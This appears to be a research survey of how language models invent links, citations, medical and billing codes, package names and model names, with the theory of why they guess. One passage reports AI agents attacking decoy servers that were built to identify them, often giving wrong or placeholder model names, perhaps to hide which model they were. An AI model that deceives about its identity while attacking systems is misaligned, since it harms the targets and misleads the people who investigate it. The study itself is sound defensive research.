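The systems in the DRBench test date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better. In the donated conversations, Amani and colleagues labelled as hallucinated 2.0% of ChatGPT's links from search results, 1.7% of DeepSeek's, 1.1% of Claude's and 0.3% of Grok's. They also put 1,000 of the users' questions to models released between February and May 2026, and labelled as hallucinated one of 534 links from GPT-5.3-chat, six of 4,406 from Grok-4.3 and 121 of 6,790 from Claude Sonnet 4.6. All of Claude's links came from its search results, so those 121 were probably real pages that no longer existed or wrong addresses from the search engine.

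Part of the improvement comes from a stricter rule. Amani and colleagues checked the archive only when a site reported that the page did not exist or had been removed. The study also covers only replies for which the model searched, and GPT-5.3-chat searched for just 140 of the 1,000 questions. A model that answers without searching has to supply any link from memory, so invented links may be more common in the replies the study left out.

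Some links that a model writes from memory are reliable, however. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT cited 8,930 links that were not in its search results, and the test labelled only 1.0% of them hallucinated. Most of the 8,930 links were to Wikipedia. A Wikipedia article's address is essentially its title, so a model can work out the address without having memorised it.

A link can work and still not support the claim it is cited for. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, then checked whether each cited page loaded, was about the right topic, and supported the claim. For the 11 leading commercial models, between 94% and 100% of links loaded. Pages that blocked the checking program also counted as failures, so invented links that led nowhere made up at most about 6% of any of these models' links. But the cited page supported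 the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases.

Longer searches widened the gap between links that load and links that support the claim. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%, while more than 92% of its links still loaded. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Another language model judged whether each page supported the claim and counted uncertain cases as failures, so these percentages may be too low. The decline is harder to dismiss, because the same judge scored both the short and long searches.

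### Why other studies find about 1%

Two companies that sell tools for search marketing report much lower rates than Rao and colleagues. *New Study* (Law, 2025) describes Ahrefs' analysis of 16 million links; Law works for Ahrefs. Among links that people clicked to reach websites that use Ahrefs' visitor statistics, 1.01% of those from ChatGPT led to a page with "404" or "not found" in its title, compared with 0.15% of those from Google Search. Among links that ChatGPT cited, whether or not anyone clicked them, 2.38% returned a 404, compared with 0.84% of the pages in Google's top 20 results.

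*ChatGPT is twice as likely to lead users to broken links* (Deda, 2025) reports SE Ranking's check of links from ChatGPT's answers to 100,000 questions. After the company excluded pages that blocked its program, 1.22% of the links returned a 404. The rate was 0.87% for Google's AI Mode, 0.65% for ordinary Google results and 0.56% for Google's AI Overviews.

The studies counted different things:

| Study | Links in the sample | What counted as a failure | Rate for OpenAI's systems |
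|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | all links in answers to 100 research tasks | any error except a 403 | 5.4% to 10.1% |
| Amani and colleagues | links cited in donated conversations | page missing or removed | 3.5% |
| Law, cited links | cited links already in Ahrefs' database | 404 | 2.38% |
| Deda | cited links, without blocked pages | 404 | 1.22% |
| Law, clicked links | links that someone clicked | "404" or "not found" in the title | 1.01% |

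Clicked links fail less often than cited ones for both Google and chatbots. Google's rate is 0.84% for cited links and 0.15% for clicked ones, so the difference must come largely from the samples. People probably click most on links to popular sites, which keep their pages working, and some error pages go uncounted because their titles contain neither phrase.

Ahrefs' figure for cited links may be too low, because the company knew the status only of pages its own crawler had recorded, which covered 62% of the links ChatGPT cited. A page that never existed is less likely to be in that database, as Law acknowledges. If one in ten of the unrecorded links led nowhere, the true rate would be about 5%. SE Ranking requested every link itself and still found a lower rate than Ahrefs, which suggests that the omission has a smaller effect.

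The definition of failure explains little of the gap between SE Ranking's figure and that of Rao and colleagues. Counting every other error code that SE Ranking recorded raises its figure from 1.22% to only about 1.5%. Differences in the questions and systems probably explain more. SE Ranking used the kinds of questions that people type into a search engine, whereas DRBench sets research tasks that call for specialised sources. Some of the models that Rao and colleagues tested were also older or smaller than the one behind ChatGPT in late 2025.

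Links also keep going dead after a chatbot has cited them. Some of the donated conversations were years old when Amani and colleagues checked the links in them, which helps explain why their 3.5% figure is higher than either company's.

The Google rates are the most useful part of the two marketing studies because they show how many dead links a system would pass on if it only copied search results. In Ahrefs' data, Perplexity (0.87%) and Gemini (0.86%) were almost level with Google (0.84%), so they probably added few invented links. ChatGPT's rate was 1.5 points higher than Google's. That excess includes both invented links and real ones that the model remembered from training but that had since died. Law's headline comparison, that assistants send people to missing pages 2.87 times as often as Google, weights six assistants equally, including one with only eight dead links. For ChatGPT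 alone, the ratio is 6.7.

Counting visits instead of links gives another figure. Deda cites an analysis by the marketing specialist Dan Hinckley in which 3.35% of visits from ChatGPT landed on a missing page. An invented link that ChatGPT gives to many people can account for many of these visits, even though a list of links would include it only once.

### Login pages for 50 brands

These studies mostly concern links to articles and other ordinary pages, where a wrong link usually leads to an error message on the right website. An error in the domain name is more serious because it sends the user to a different website.

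The security company Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to 50 brands, in everyday wording such as "I lost my bookmark". According to Netcraft's breakdown, the models suggested 131 addresses on 97 domains, and 33 of those domains, or 34%, did not belong to the brand. Of the 33, 28 were unregistered or inactive, which leaves many of them open for a criminal to register, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* mistakenly reports the 34% as a share of the 131 addresses, and Security Boulevard's *Report Finds LLMs Are Prone to Be Exploited by Phishing Campaigns* (2025) repeats the mistake.

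Netcraft counted each domain once, however often the models gave it, so its 34% is the share of distinct domains that were wrong. That doesn't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could end up on the wrong site. Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, giving the bank's real domain nine times and an invented one once. Half of the domains on the list are wrong, but only one answer in ten is. Asking more often makes the list look worse, because the real domain is already on it and each newly invented one adds an entry. The share of wrong answers was therefore probably well below 34%, although it can't be calculated from the published figures.

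Netcraft also reports that regional banks and credit unions fared worse than global brands, much as smaller firms did in Searchable's London test. The company sells services that find and remove fraudulent websites, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

A chatbot that searches the web can still give users a dangerous link. When Netcraft asked Perplexity for the Wells Fargo login page, the top link led to a fraudulent copy of the bank's site built with Google's free website service. Perplexity had not invented the link and the page was live, so a test that only checks whether links open would have passed it.

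## Measuring invented reference numbers, database codes and package names

Invented reference numbers, medical codes and package names are easier to identify than invented links. A dead link may once have worked, but these identifiers are listed in registers, so a program can look up each one to see whether it exists and what it belongs to. Published error rates still range from under 4% to over 90%, partly because some identifiers are harder to memorise or work out than others, and partly because testers differed in what they asked for and what they counted as wrong.

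### References to papers and court cases

A model may cite a paper that doesn't exist, or cite a real paper with the wrong number. A reader can correct a wrong number by searching for the paper's title, but can't correct a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models to supply it with a DOI or PubMed number. The models date from March 2023 to May 2026 and had no web search. The team searched four bibliographic indexes for each title, then checked whether the number led to the same paper. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes listed, 30.9% named a real paper with a working number, and 12.0% named a real paper without a working number. The models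 declined to give a reference in the other 1.7%.

In the Topaz study, when a model named a real paper, it failed to supply a working DOI or PubMed number 28% of the time. In the Linardon study, GPT-4o got 37.8% of the DOIs for real papers wrong. The two figures measure different things because Topaz and colleagues accepted either kind of number. A reference with a wrong DOI passed if its PubMed number was correct, while a reference with no number failed.

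Some of the wrong numbers belonged to other papers. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and the heart, but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. PubMed numbers its records in sequence, as the preprint server arXiv does within each month, so an invented number usually belongs to another paper.

Of the references without a working number, 32% also had the wrong journal, compared with 3% of those with one. When the number and journal were both wrong, the model probably had only vague information about the paper. In the other two-thirds of references without a working number, it gave the right title and journal but couldn't supply the number.

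The share of responses in which the model invented the paper ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model from the French company Mistral. However, Claude Opus 4.8 declined more than half of the requests. It invented 21.3% of the references it supplied, compared with about 13% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. The five models released in 2026 invented the paper in 35.3% of responses. Ordinary requests may produce fewer inventions. Of the 69 passages, 50 came from papers that had printed an invented reference at that point, so a suitable real source may have been unusually hard to find.

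Sorting references by title can also misclassify some. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes titles that closely paraphrase a real paper's title but differ too much to match any record. Topaz and colleagues would have counted a paper with such a title as invented even if the DOI led to the real paper. The same study reports that models often left the DOI blank or wrote "n/a" under one set of instructions, and occasionally made up well-formed DOIs under others. A tester should therefore look up the DOI as well as the title, and count missing DOIs separately from wrong ones.

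Audits of published papers find far fewer invented references, partly because authors and reviewers remove some and partly because people still write many references without a model. Denny, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, confirmed three invented references in a computing education conference's 2025 papers and 17 in its 2026 papers, where they appeared in 2.3% of papers. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 in a set of 50 survey papers about AI, 11 of them in two papers. An earlier version of that audit had extracted no references from 16 papers, including three of the four that contained inventions. A program finds no inventions in a reference list it can't read, which is the same result it gives for a clean list, so an audit should also report how many references it read.

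Court citations are hard to check by number alone. A US citation such as 347 U.S. 483 gives the volume, the series of law reports and the first page of the case, here *Brown v. Board of Education*. Almost any page number in a real volume falls within some case. Page 490, for example, is still part of *Brown*, and *Bolling v. Sharpe* begins on page 497. An invented citation with a plausible volume and page therefore usually leads to a real case with a different name, so a checker must also compare the names. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of court decisions involving invented citations. It shows which errors reach judges, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because it leaves out the correct citations that models produce and the invented ones that nobody caught.

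### Medical codes that don't exist

SNOMED CT is a catalogue of medical concepts that lets hospital computers process records that use different words for the same thing. Each concept has a numeric code, such as 22298006 for a heart attack. The last digit is a check digit and the two before it show the type of code, which leaves 22298 to identify the concept.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on coding the medical terms in hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, 11% to 19% of their codes did not exist in the current US edition of the coding system, depending on the model and the instructions. Some of these codes were obsolete or came from another country's edition, so the models did not invent all of them.

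The paper's introduction gives a higher range, 20% to 55%, because it counts each distinct code once, as Netcraft did with login domains.

Real codes for the wrong concept were more common than non-existent codes. When Born and colleagues marked the terms for the model to code, GPT-5.2 gave the right code 30% of the time, a non-existent one 14% and a real but wrong one 56%. For Claude Opus 4.6, 45% of codes were right, 14% were non-existent and 41% were real but wrong. The share of real but wrong codes is less certain because it depends on the answer key. The researchers work for a company whose coding software helped to produce that key, and they marked codes wrong even if only slightly too broad or too narrow.

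### Knowing a term but not its number

The Human Phenotype Ontology lists the signs and symptoms of disease and gives each one a seven-digit number. Tremor, for example, is HP:0001337. The Gene Ontology does the same for biological terms, including the parts of a cell. Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, asked GPT-4o for the numbers of 18,988 phenotype terms and 4,023 cell-part terms. It gave the correct number for 8.8% of the phenotype terms and 17.8% of the cell-part terms. The model was instructed to return only the identifier, with no option to decline.

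GPT-4o can explain what a tremor is and still fail to give its identifier, HP:0001337, because the word appears in text far more often than the identifier. Hier and colleagues counted terms and identifiers in PubMed Central, a collection of full-text medical papers. Phenotype terms such as "tremor" appeared 30,903 times on average, while their identifiers appeared 1.1 times. Terms for cell parts were rarer, at 3,962 appearances, but their identifiers were more common, at 9.9. GPT-4o was about twice as accurate for cell parts as for phenotypes, so its accuracy followed the frequency of the identifiers rather than the terms.

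The same pattern held within each vocabulary. About 40% of the phenotype terms did not appear in any disease description in the ontology's own records, and only 0.3% of answers for those terms were right. The overall accuracy implies that about 15% of answers for the remaining terms were right.

Phenotype numbers that begin with three zeros were also easier for models to get right. Hier and colleagues suggest that models split these numbers into tokens more consistently. A simpler possibility is that models have only four digits left to get right after producing the zeros. But there was almost no such effect for the Gene Ontology, so neither explanation is secure.

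The choice of terms can change the result as much as the choice of model. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, also asked GPT-4o for Gene Ontology numbers and found 35.6% right, twice the rate in the other study. They sampled from 1,839 cell-part terms, about as many as researchers had used to describe proteins, so the sample probably left out the unused terms, which models almost always get wrong.

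GPT-4o did far better with gene symbols, giving the right one for 95.3% of proteins. These symbols usually abbreviate a name, as TP53 does for "tumor protein p53", so a model can work out much of the symbol from the name, which it can't do for a code like 0001337, for tremor.

The SNOMED CT study is only weak evidence against this account. Born and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept was and how often the models gave a non-existent code for it. But they measured how often concepts occurred in discharge summaries, which mostly describe conditions in words and which hospitals don't put online, so their measure reveals little about how often a model saw the code during training. They also measured whether the codes existed, while Hier and colleagues measured whether codes were correct.

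### Billing codes

Billing codes fall between gene symbols and phenotype numbers, because part of the code has a meaning. In the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the first three characters usually give the general condition and the rest add detail. *Automated Translation of Chronic Disease Diagnosis Codes* tested GPT-4 on translating 1,272 codes from ICD-10 to ICD-9. With the best prompt, GPT-4 got the first three digits right for 84.3% of the codes, but all five digits right for only 48.6%.

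*AI integration in nephrology* summarises another study, in which GPT-4 wrote billing codes from their official descriptions. It was exactly right for 45.9% of codes in the American version of the ninth edition and 33.9% in the longer and more detailed tenth. It did better on short and frequently used codes. The article's own test covered only codes related to kidney disease and found 99% accuracy for ChatGPT 4.0. Specialists reuse a small set of codes, so a score on that set is weak evidence of accuracy on the tens of thousands of others.

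Models can memorise these codes if trained on the list. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* describes training on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions, which raised exact matches from under 1% to 97%. After further training, the exact match rate on real clinical notes was 69.2%. Notes are harder because the model must first decide which condition the doctor meant.

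### Invented package names

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registers, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 samples of code. Only about 7% of the output contained an install command, so the researchers got most of the package names by asking each model which packages the code or task required. They compared the 2.23 million names with the registers' lists and found that 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for openly available ones.

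Models often repeat the same invented name. The team took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A name that appears every time is the model's most likely output, so making the output less random will not remove it. The 43% describes the names users are likely to see rather than all the names a model might invent, because a name that a model produces every time is more likely to appear in the first run and enter the sample.

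Newer models have not clearly improved on the best of that group. Churilov (*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named did not exist, compared with 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo in the earlier study. The comparison is rough because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked for lists.

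Together, the five models invented 2,282 different names, including 104 that all five invented. More than half of those 104 are one character away from the name of a real package. A nearly correct name doesn't help, just as a nearly correct phone number doesn't, because the installer fetches only the exact name.

The ranking of the models depends on whether the rate is per package or per response. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package, 5.0%, but the lowest per response, 2.2%. It refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts, and those responses count only in the per-response rate.

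Earlier versions of Churilov's study gave higher rates, from 4.6% to 6.1%. The largest correction was for correct code that had been counted as an error. A Python program loads the package opencv-python with the line "import cv2", so a checker that treats cv2 as a package name may wrongly report it as invented. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found a similar problem with modules that come with Python. Counting those as inventions raised the average Python rate for eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%. Both averages are high partly because the eight include very small models, such as one with 1.5 billion parameters that invented 48% of the packages it named.

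### Accounts, plugins and versions in generated code

Generated code also names the accounts that host other people's code, the websites it loads files from, and the versions it needs. In *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, Li and Gao (2025) turned questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow into about 439,000 prompts and gave them to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1.

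Depending on the model, 1.7% to 3.4% of the web domains and 5.8% to 18.0% of the accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub in the models' output did not exist. The domain figures include some addresses that had expired rather than been invented, such as camanjs.com, which once belonged to a real package. The models also invented packages in links to content delivery networks, which serve package files from a web address. Li and Gao found between 24 and 200 such packages per model but do not say how many links they checked.

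The worst results were for plugins that automate testing and publishing on GitHub, of which between 70% and 96% could not be found. A plugin's identifier combines an account name and a repository name, and both must be right. The method may also have encouraged invention, because Li and Gao took questions about other automation services and replaced the service's name with GitHub's. Some of the resulting questions may require a plugin that nobody has written. Version numbers were wrong less often, in 2.2% to 9.1% of cases, but some errors were large. GPT-4o-mini specified version 23 of a plugin that had only reached version 3.

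For packages, the average rate was 33% to 53%, far above the rates in Churilov's study. Part of the gap is due to older models, and much of the rest is due to the prompts. GPT-4o-mini invented 8.4% of its Python packages when it answered a programmer's question, but 37.1% when the prompt explicitly asked for a package. The programming language PHP raised the average further because its package names have two parts, the publisher and the package, and models often gave only one. Li and Gao counted these incomplete names as invented.

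In the programming language Go, a package's name is usually a web address. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) reports that models invented more than half of the GitHub addresses they gave for Go packages. The models had correctly learned that Go packages tend to be on GitHub, but they made up the repositories.

### Models that give another model's name

Software that calls a language model has to supply the model's exact name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers to identify the models behind AI agents that attacked them. The servers asked each agent for its model's name before giving it anything useful. In 7,854 of 16,925 replies, the agent gave the wrong model name.

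This does not mean that models get their own name wrong 46% of the time. The agents were attacking a server, which may have given them a reason to hide. The servers also rejected placeholders and the names of retired models, so agents kept trying. In one run, Grok 4.6 sent 123 requests under 69 different strings. A quarter of all replies contained a placeholder such as "x", while 18% named a retired model and 1% named another model in the test. In 89% of runs, the agent gave its true name at some point, and in 76% it gave that name first.

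Of the 15 models, 13 at some point used the retired name of a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although none of them was that model. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that such names are common in training data. A new model's own name is bound to be rarer there because most of the text was written before the model existed.

The researchers ignored dates at the end of names, so some of the names they counted as correct also contained errors. Claude Sonnet 5 once output claude-sonnet-5-20250929 as its own name, with a date that belongs to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. A program that used that string might well fail.

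### How the types compare

The length of the free part explains only some of the differences between identifiers. Phenotype and Gene Ontology numbers both have seven digits, yet GPT-4o got twice as many Gene Ontology numbers right. The rates below can't be used to rank the identifiers, because some include only identifiers that don't exist and others include every wrong answer.

| Identifier | Free part | Public register | Measured error rate | Models tested | Source |
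|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US phone number | 4 digits, if the model knows the first six | none that names the holder | 30% to 36% not on the company's service page | 2025 or later | Seer Interactive |
| Web link | from nothing to the whole path | none | 3% to 13% classed as invented | 2025 or earlier | Rao and colleagues |
| DOI or PubMed number | varies by publisher for DOIs; up to 8 digits for PubMed | CrossRef, PubMed | 28% of real papers lacked a working number | 2023–2026 | Topaz and colleagues |
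| US court citation | volume and page numbers | published law reports | a count of known cases, not a rate | various | Charlotin's database |
| SNOMED CT code | all but the last three digits | yes, under licence | 11% to 19% non-existent; 55% to 70% wrong in total when the terms were marked | 2025–2026 | Born and colleagues |
| ICD-10 billing code | up to 7 characters, some with a meaning | yes | 66% wrong | GPT-4 (2023) | *AI integration in nephrology* |
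| Human Phenotype Ontology number | 7 digits | yes | 91% wrong | GPT-4o (2024) | Hier and colleagues |
| Gene Ontology number | 7 digits | yes | 82% wrong for all cell-part terms | GPT-4o (2024) | Hier and colleagues |
| Gene symbol | short, since most symbols abbreviate a name | yes | 5% wrong | GPT-4o (2024) | Pericharla and colleagues |
| Python or JavaScript package | a name, often descriptive | PyPI, npm | 3.6% to 5.0% non-existent | 2025–2026 | Churilov |
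| GitHub account | a name | GitHub | 6% to 18% non-existent | 2023–2024 | Li and Gao |
| GitHub workflow plugin | an account name and a repository name | GitHub | 70% to 96% non-existent | 2023–2024 | Li and Gao |
| Plugin version | a version number | GitHub | 2% to 9% non-existent | 2023–2024 | Li and Gao |
| A model's own name | name, version and sometimes a date | developers' model lists | 24% of runs did not give the true name first | 2026 | Pasquini and colleagues |

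## Why a model guesses at an identifier it has not learned

A model fabricates an identifier when it lacks the right one and writes one anyway. The training data may never have contained the right identifier, or the model may not have stored it, and there is a theorem for each case. The reason the model then writes one anyway is less settled. The best-known explanation is that tests reward guessing, but this explains long strings of digits poorly.

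### Judging statements and writing them

Kalai and colleagues compare writing a true statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is true. Their argument concerns base models, which have only been through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then turn the base model into a chatbot through further training, called post-training, which is partly meant to reduce false answers.

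A base model gives every possible statement a probability, so it can also serve as a judge that accepts statements above some threshold and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues set the threshold at 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong statements. They test the judge on a mixture of half true statements and half randomly chosen wrong ones, and prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ.

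V is the number of valid statements, so V/E is tiny for identifiers. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, the gap between the share of the model's output that exceeds the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

Suppose a plumber's phone number has 10,000 possible endings and nothing in the training text points to the right one. A calibrated model gives each ending a probability of 1 in 10,000. This is below the threshold of 1 in 9,999, so the judge rejects every ending, including the true one. The true ending makes up half the test, so the judge is wrong 50% of the time. By the formula, the model's error rate when it writes an ending is then at least 99.99%, which matches the chance that a random ending is wrong.

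A model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors, and the formula permits this because δ is then 1. All of that model's output exceeds the threshold, while none of the training text does if the text always gives a number. Fabrication is therefore avoidable, but only if the model departs from the statistics of its training text, which pretraining discourages. Training would scale the model's higher probabilities up or down if that alone improved its predictions of text, so δ ends up small.

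### Counting facts that appear once

To estimate how often a base model will be wrong, Kalai and colleagues define arbitrary facts as answers drawn at random and independently, with one right answer per question. Knowing one plumber's number, for example, doesn't help predict another's. In most identifiers, the part that no rule determines fits this definition well.

The estimate depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of facts of a given kind that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of times facts of that kind appear. Suppose the data state plumbers' phone numbers 1,000 times, with 200 numbers appearing once and another 100 appearing eight times each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%, even though two-thirds of the distinct numbers appear only once.

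Singletons indicate how much the data have missed. If 20% of the statements so far concern a plumber who appears only once, there is a roughly 20% chance that the next statement will concern a plumber who has not appeared before. This method goes back to Alan Turing. In the theorem, a model may remember every number it has seen, including singletons, and its errors come from the plumbers who never appeared in the data.

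For N training examples and E wrong answers per question, the theorem states that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Kalai and colleagues give the example that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This minimum is an approximation for very large datasets. For a perfectly calibrated model, their formula guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% with 100 million birthday statements and about 8% with one million, but gives no guarantee with 10,000. They also prove that some calibrated model has an error rate no higher than about the share of facts that appear once, so the best calibrated model can't get much more than 20% wrong.

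The theorem extends Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which did not cover questions or abstentions. The newer theorem allows the training data to contain replies such as "I don't know", so adding them doesn't by itself remove the errors.

None of this work measures the singleton rate for phone numbers or DOIs. The closest evidence comes from Hier and colleagues, who found that the ID numbers of phenotype terms appear an average of 1.1 times each in a large collection of medical papers, which means that many appear once or never.

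Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This is half the increase that the singleton rate alone would give, but miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it from the singleton rate.

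They then trained small language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut false statements by about 40% in one model, T5-small. It increased false statements in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repetition early in training reduced false statements in the GPT-2 models, but only by 8% to 10%.

The T5 result would be of little help to someone who wants a particular phone number. The 40% reduction applies to text the model wrote unprompted, where it could favour the biographies it had seen most. When Miao and Kearns asked for a named person's details, accuracy was roughly the same as before the repetition, whereas it kept improving with ordinary training.

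### What the singleton theorem leaves out

The theorem applies to calibrated models, and post-training often damages calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's data showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in this sense. The singleton rate therefore can't predict how often a finished chatbot gives a wrong number, especially one with web search.

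Poor calibration doesn't prevent fabrication unless the model also stops producing new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that under similar assumptions, a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will almost certainly give some to false ones. More training data doesn't remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing new statements. With phone numbers the reason is easy to see, since a number the model has never seen beside a plumber's name has almost no chance of being that plumber's. Without a lookup, the model can avoid guessing only by repeating a number it has seen or abstaining.

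These proofs assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fails for identifiers that follow a pattern. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, instead assume a set of plausible candidates, each with a probability of being true between α and β. The ratio of right to wrong answers among those candidates then lies between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β). If a company's usual pattern gives the right email address for 80% of its staff, a model that applies it will write about four correct addresses for each wrong one. If the identifier is eight random digits, the ratio is one correct answer to 99,999,999 wrong ones.

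Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences. Models trained on data with more singletons gave more correct answers that were absent from the training data. A tendency to go beyond the data can therefore be useful where there is a pattern to learn, but it also produces wrong phone numbers.

The theorem also assumes that people ask about things as often as the training text mentions them. Chatbot users may ask about obscure organisations, such as a little-known clinic, more often than that, and would then see more errors. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no mistakes, so it leaves out errors copied from outdated or false pages. It also doesn't cover questions whose right answer depends on something the user hasn't mentioned, such as which country they need a helpline in.

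### When memory is too small

The singleton theorem covers errors on facts the model has never seen. Guo and Li study the opposite case, in which training has covered every true item but the model doesn't have enough memory to store them all. They treat the model as a membership test. It receives a statement such as "this plumber's number is 07…" and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the statement is on the list of true ones.

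Their main theorem gives the least memory that such a test needs. For n true items, it is

n × KL(μK‖μN) bits,

plus a remainder that becomes negligible per item as the list grows. Here μK describes how the model's confidence varies over true items and μN how it varies over false ones. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different the two distributions are. The theorem applies when true items are a tiny fraction of all plausible ones, as phone numbers are.

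In the simplest case, the model accepts every true item and wrongly accepts a fraction ε of the false ones. KL is the average, over true items, of the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between how often the model gives its response to true items and how often it gives the same response to false ones. Here that ratio is always 1/ε, so KL is log2(1/ε) bits per item.

Storing an identifier with eight free digits takes about 26.6 bits of memory, because the digits have 100 million possible values and log2(100,000,000) is about 26.6.

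| False-acceptance rate | Memory per identifier | Wrong values accepted for each identifier, out of 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 10 million |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 19.9 bits | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 26.6 bits | 1 |

A model can be fairly good at rejecting wrong identifiers and still be unable to write the right one. With 6.6 bits per identifier, a model rejects 99% of wrong values, but a million wrong values still pass for each person. Even at 19.9 bits, a model that picked at random from the values it accepts would be right about once in 101 tries. Guo and Li's theorem concerns recognising identifiers, and writing one is harder because the model has to single out one value from all the possible ones.

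Guo and Li prove that under log-loss, the standard penalty for assigning a low probability to what turns out to be true, a model with limited memory does best by giving all true items the same high confidence, say 90%. It gives most false items zero confidence and the remaining false items the same 90%.

One way to picture this is a memory that stores a seven-bit fingerprint of each true pairing of name and number. A false pairing has a 1 in 128 chance of matching a stored fingerprint, and the memory can't distinguish one that matches from a true pairing. A rule that withheld every number below 90% confidence would let these false pairings through, and a rule strict enough to block them would also block the true ones.

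It is less clear whether real models are this short of memory. In Guo and Li's experiments, small models trained from scratch stored about two bits per parameter (adjustable number). At that rate, 100 million eight-digit identifiers would need about 1.3 billion parameters, and large models have many more. But Guo and Li argue that little of this capacity is available for random facts, because training discourages pure memorisation and gives priority to grammar and other patterns that improve more predictions.

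In an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 synthetic personal profiles, a model with about 253 million parameters was right only about 40% of the time about people who appeared four times in training. At two bits per parameter, it had room for more than 1,200 bits per profile, so size alone doesn't explain the failures. A model with 7.2 million parameters got nearly all of these people wrong. When the models failed, they wrote fluent profiles with false details instead of omitting them. A model can therefore fail to learn facts it has seen several times, so the singleton rate, which counts only unseen facts as errors, will tend to understate how often a model gets rare identifiers wrong.

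### The experiment with ISBNs

Guo and Li first tested their prediction on random strings of 15 letters. They trained small models to accept 15,145 of these strings as true and reject all others as false. As predicted, the models gave some false strings the same high confidence as true ones. The models' confidence scores implied about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum. When training penalised missing a true string more heavily than accepting a false one, the models missed fewer true strings but accepted far more false ones.

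The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, an existing language model with two billion parameters. Guo and Li froze it and trained small add-on modules, with 104,448 or 208,896 parameters, to recognise either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs from the Open Library catalogue. They made false ISBNs by taking the first four digits from real ones, randomising the next eight and calculating the correct check digit, so that a model couldn't reject them by their format alone.

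Across 12 runs, the confidence scores implied between 14% and 22% more memory than the minimum. False ISBNs again clustered at the same high confidence as real ones. In one run, the model had stored about 3.4 bits per ISBN, which corresponds to accepting roughly one false ISBN in eleven by the formula for the simplest case.

The ISBN runs fell in the same range as the runs with random numbers, and Guo and Li conclude that the model's earlier knowledge of ISBNs did not measurably change the trade-off between memory and errors. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because they calculated the minimum for each run from that run's own error rates. If knowledge of publisher codes had helped the model reject false ISBNs, its error rates would have fallen and the minimum would have risen, so the ratio could have stayed the same. The more important result is that the ratio shows the errors have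 the predicted shape.

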